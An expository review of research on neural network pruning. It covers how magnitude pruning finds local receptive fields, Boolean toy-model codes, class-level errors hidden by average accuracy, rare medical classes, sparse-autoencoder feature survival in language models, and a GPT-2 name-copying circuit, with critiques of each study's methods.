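Redman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, propose that pruning and training reinforce each other. Photographs contain sharp edges, which create relationships among three or more pixels that correlations between pairs can't describe. A unit that reads a small patch responds strongly to the few images with an edge there and weakly to the rest. If a unit instead adds up unrelated pixels from all over the image, its total is closer to a bell curve. They measure this difference by the kurtosis of the unit's total, λ:

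kurtosis = E[(λ − λ̄)⁴] / (E[(λ − λ̄)²])²

where E is the average over images and λ̄ is the average total. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A total that is 1 for one image in a hundred, −1 for another one in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of 50.

In the proposed loop, pruning removes weights that blur a unit's response to edges, which raises the kurtosis. The next round of training starts from this sharper response and concentrates the large weights on a smaller patch, so the next pruning step removes more of the weights outside that patch.

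Redman and colleagues tested the idea on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They pruned the network in ten rounds, removing 30% of the remaining weights each time, which left 2.8% of the original weights. In each round, they reset the remaining weights to their values at step 1,000 of the 40,000 training steps.

First, Redman and colleagues trained the same network on artificial images with roughly the same averages and pairwise correlations as the photographs but no sharp edges. Pruning then produced no local receptive fields. However, the artificial images may have lacked more than sharp edges. The team modelled each colour channel separately, which removed correlations between colours, and had only about 100 photographs per class to estimate the correlations among 1,024 pixels.

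They then tracked the kurtosis over the rounds of pruning on real photographs. It rose in almost every round and ended higher than when they did all the pruning at once, which also gave noisier, less local patterns. Random pruning didn't raise the kurtosis much, so having fewer inputs per unit can't be the whole cause.

The third test uses the cavity score, which is the relative change in a unit's kurtosis when one of its weights is set to zero. If the kurtosis is 5 with the weight and 5.5 without it, the score is (5.5 − 5)/5 = 0.1, and removing the weight makes the unit's response more selective. In each round, the weights about to be pruned had a positive average score, while those that would survive until a later round had a negative one. For example, the weights pruned in round 8 had a clearly negative average until seven rounds of pruning had changed the units around them.

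The evidence from Redman and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that magnitude pruning increases the kurtosis as much as possible. A positive average means that the removals tended to increase the kurtosis, but removing other weights might have increased it more. Redman and colleagues also found no strong relationship between a weight's cavity score and its size at the point where they measured the score. Pruning by the cavity score would test the mechanism more directly, but they leave that for later work.

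Still, the local patterns are good evidence that a magnitude mask can contain information about the task, at least when the network has to learn that information itself. This may help explain why Su and colleagues could choose masks using scrambled images without losing accuracy. Their convolutional networks already had local receptive fields, so there was less information left for the masks to capture.

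Deeper in a network, a connection's position no longer corresponds to a place in the image, so researchers look at what whole units respond to. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted the units in ResNet-50 that detect concepts people can recognise. Lottery-ticket pruning left the count unchanged until accuracy began to fall, and never raised it. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes a network in which some units responded to recognisable concepts as soon as the surviving weights were reset to their random starting values. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a mask alone can improve an untrained network.

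### Boolean formulae and the timing of magnitude

It is usually hard to tell what a mask has preserved, because nobody knows in advance which features a network should learn. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (May 2026), Bebchuk and Shavit avoided this problem by training small networks on Boolean formulae. Each formula has several clauses of four variables. A clause is true if all four of its variables are true, and the formula is true if any clause is true.

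A hidden unit can check a clause by adding the clause's four variables, each 0 or 1, and subtracting 3. The ReLU then gives a positive output only if all four are 1. The trained networks learned something similar. Units that push the answer towards "true" respond positively to all four variables of a clause, while units that push it towards "false" respond positively to one and negatively to three. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

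The network mixes the variables before they reach the weights that can be pruned. If C₀ is the table that does the mixing and W₁ the table of weights, the hidden units respond to the original variables according to

C₁ = W₁C₀

so removing one entry of W₁ can change a unit's response to every variable. Suppose there are two variables, the rows of C₀ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Its responses to the variables are 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Deleting the smaller weight makes both responses 0.6. If the unit needs to respond clearly to both variables, pruning has improved it without any training.

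Something like this happened in a network that Bebchuk and Shavit describe in detail. They kept the largest 25% of its trained first-layer weights:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network, trained | 97.8% |
| Masked, trained values, no retraining | 72.5% |
| Masked, starting values, no retraining | 85.6% |
| Masked, starting values, retrained | 96.3% |

Applying the mask to the starting weights created many new codes. Retraining then added more, but often on different units than in the full network. The full and sparse networks had similar accuracy but quite different sets of codes.

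Bebchuk and Shavit also compared ways of choosing the mask at different points in training, from the start to epoch 20. Some rules scored how close each unit was to a code, or how quickly it was moving towards one. These rules identified emerging codes early in training, when weight size was still a poor guide. Later, masks chosen by magnitude gave nearly the same accuracy, because training had made many of the weights that support the codes large. They still recovered substantially fewer exact codes.

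The comparison is somewhat unfair to the magnitude rule, because the code-based rules use the list of variables in each clause, which is part of the answer the network has to learn. Nobody has such a list for an image or language model. In the widest networks, with 128 or 256 hidden units, all the rules reached nearly perfect accuracy.

The finding about timing is the most likely to apply to other networks. In Frankle and colleagues' tests on ResNet-20, pruning by the weights' current sizes also became a good rule only late in training. The toy model suggests a reason for this, but it doesn't establish that ResNets encode their features in the ranking of weights in the same way. Bebchuk and Shavit are also cautious about generalizing. They compare their result to a cure for cancer in mice and don't expect the same codes in other kinds of network.

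### Errors that average accuracy hides

A pruned network can keep its average accuracy while getting worse on some examples and better on others. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) were among the first to measure this, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They used Zhu and Gupta's gradual magnitude pruning on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and trained 30 networks at each sparsity. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images got a different most common answer from the 30 pruned networks than from the unpruned ones.

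| Network | Accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | | |
| 30% sparse | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparse | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparse | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparse | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Unpruned, weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The last row serves as a control, because storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely changes a network. That row still has 2,019 changed answers, so a count of about 2,000 probably reflects chance differences between groups of trained networks. The significance test would also flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance. The networks at 30% sparsity therefore show little sign of selective damage. At 50%, more classes are affected than chance would explain, and by 70% both counts are well above the control's.

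The images whose answers changed after pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all the test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample of 1,230 images, about half of them with changed answers. Of the images with changed answers, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images with changed answers and 9% of the others. Some of these images may therefore have had no clear right answer.

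Pruning also made the networks less able to cope with altered images. At 90% sparsity, a pruned network's accuracy was 40% lower than an unpruned network's on images with random speckling ("shot noise"), but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their spare capacity for unusual examples. That is plausible, but they didn't test random pruning or any other rule for choosing individual weights, so the damage may come from having fewer weights, regardless of which ones are removed.

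### Rare diseases

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues compared magnitude, SNIP, GraSP and random pruning on two image networks, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no disease and 88 of the rarest condition. They measured performance on each class by average precision, which is high when the network ranks images of that class above the rest.

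Performance on the rarer classes generally fell sooner, and by a larger proportion, under all four rules. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several redundant ways to recognise common diseases but depends on a few connections to recognise a rare one. They did not test this directly.

Some of the trend may come from how Khalid and colleagues measured it. A network that guesses has an average precision about equal to the class's share of the test images, 38% for "no disease" but only 0.3% for the rarest class. If the common class starts at 0.6 and the rare one at 0.1, and pruning halves each one's advantage over guessing, the common class falls to 0.49, a loss of 18%, and the rare class falls to 0.05, a loss of nearly half. Only the rare class then passes the 20% loss that they used to mark serious damage, even though both lost the same share of what the network had learned.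 This mainly affects the few most common classes, so it probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

Khalid and colleagues compared pruning methods on medical images and found that SNIP kept the most accuracy overall. Magnitude pruning was competitive at low and moderate sparsity, but its accuracy collapsed at high sparsity, and random pruning did badly at all but the lowest sparsity. However, they pruned by magnitude and at random after training, with no retraining, whereas they computed the SNIP and GraSP masks before training on the medical images, so those networks could adapt to the missing connections. They acknowledge this difference when describing their methods, but later credit SNIP's advantage to its use of gradients.

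The comparison between magnitude and random pruning is more informative, since neither network was retrained. Large weights mattered more than randomly selected ones. But both rules harmed rare classes more than common ones, so the problem isn't specific to magnitude pruning.

### Rare features in language models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, March 2026) seems to find the opposite. It reports that a language model's rarely used features survive pruning better than its frequently used ones.

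They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that describes a model's activations (the list of numbers at some point inside it) as a sum of a few directions:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, b is a constant, and z is how strongly the feature is active. The autoencoders have between 9,216 and 18,432 features, but only 64 can be active for any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal citations or percentage signs.

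Borobia and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned one. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other autoencoder were each other's closest match and pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They did not retrain the models after pruning. The last two columns give the share of features that survived:

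| Model and pruning | Perplexity, before → after | Rarest fifth of features | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
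| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |

Their explanation is that frequent features are easy to disrupt because they share weights with many others, while rare features rely on more separate sets of weights.

Borobia and colleagues' method of matching features has a serious problem. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting values, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. When they compared autoencoders trained on the original and pruned models, often more than 50% matched. They take this gap as proof that they are measuring a real effect of pruning. But they used the autoencoders with random seed 0 for these comparisons, so the two probably began with identical features. A feature in this kind of autoencoder changes mostly when it is active, so rare features have less opportunity to move away from their starting directions. They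 could match just because neither copy had changed much.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) makes this explanation more likely. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared seed had inflated the matches in an earlier study of a different question. With different seeds, 42% of the features matched in a small language model, and longer training increased the overlap. The much lower figure from Borobia and colleagues suggests that they did not train their autoencoders for long enough.

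Rarely active features are also less likely to reappear when autoencoders are trained from different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did, and removing the less stable features affected the model's predictions much less. Paulo and Belrose also found that the least active features were the ones no other autoencoder shared, but many unshared features were more active than the shared ones.

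Survival in this sense is also a poor indicator of whether the model still works. Magnitude pruning left Llama 3.2 1B useless, with a perplexity of 2,583, but 77% of its rarest features counted as surviving. On Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning but damaged the model's predictions more.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether surviving features matter more. They removed the 100 best-matching and 100 worst-matching features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The two groups' averages differed by at most 1.2%, which they interpret as evidence that survival is unrelated to importance. But their procedure also replaces the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. That replacement changes the predictions even when no feature is removed, and it is the same for every feature, so it could easily hide any difference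 between the groups. They would need to compare each result with the predictions from the copy with no feature removed.

For now, the survival of rare features probably doesn't conflict with the worse performance on rare classes, partly because the two kinds of rarity differ. A rare feature is seldom active, while a rare disease has few examples in the training data. Even if a direction for a rare disease survived in the activations, pruning could weaken the later connections that turn it into a diagnosis. Repeating the feature comparison with different seeds for the original and pruned models would show whether any conflict remains.

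### A circuit that points to the wrong name

In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka's *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* tested how pruning affects GPT-2's ability to complete a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this. The full model preferred the right name in 94.8% of sentences. After Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the feed-forward units by magnitude, without retraining, it did so in 17.7%. All 26 heads remained, but some of the most important ones now copied the wrong name.

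Perplexity on simple stories did not reflect how bad this was. This model had a perplexity of 74.6, while a model with a random 30% of its attention heads removed had a perplexity of 140.1 but chose the right name twice as often.

The result's implications for weight size are unclear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write in their method section that they removed the units with the smallest incoming weights, but they attribute the failure to removing the largest ones. If they removed the smallest, small units were essential for this task, and removing them was worse than removing random units (35.6% correct). If they removed the largest, the experiment shows only that removing large units is harmful. Either way, they removed whole units, so the result is weak evidence about individual connections.

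### What equal accuracy can show

When a pruned network is as accurate as the original, this shows only that the surviving connections are good enough on average. Two networks that each classify 760 of 1,000 images correctly could disagree on as many as 480 of them. Some disagreement is normal even between unpruned networks. Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that pruning adds little to it at 30% sparsity and a good deal at 70%, where average accuracy has fallen by less than two points.

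Looking inside the network also doesn't settle whether magnitude pruning preserves what the network learned. Frankle and Bau found that the number of recognisable units stayed level for as long as accuracy did, which is some evidence that pruning preserves it. But the number can stay the same while the units change, and in the Boolean networks, retraining often rebuilt a code elsewhere.

Equal accuracy before and after pruning is thus good evidence that a network does not need the removed connections for typical examples, but weak evidence that they were never important. Researchers have to test rare or difficult examples separately, using enough of them to distinguish the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs.
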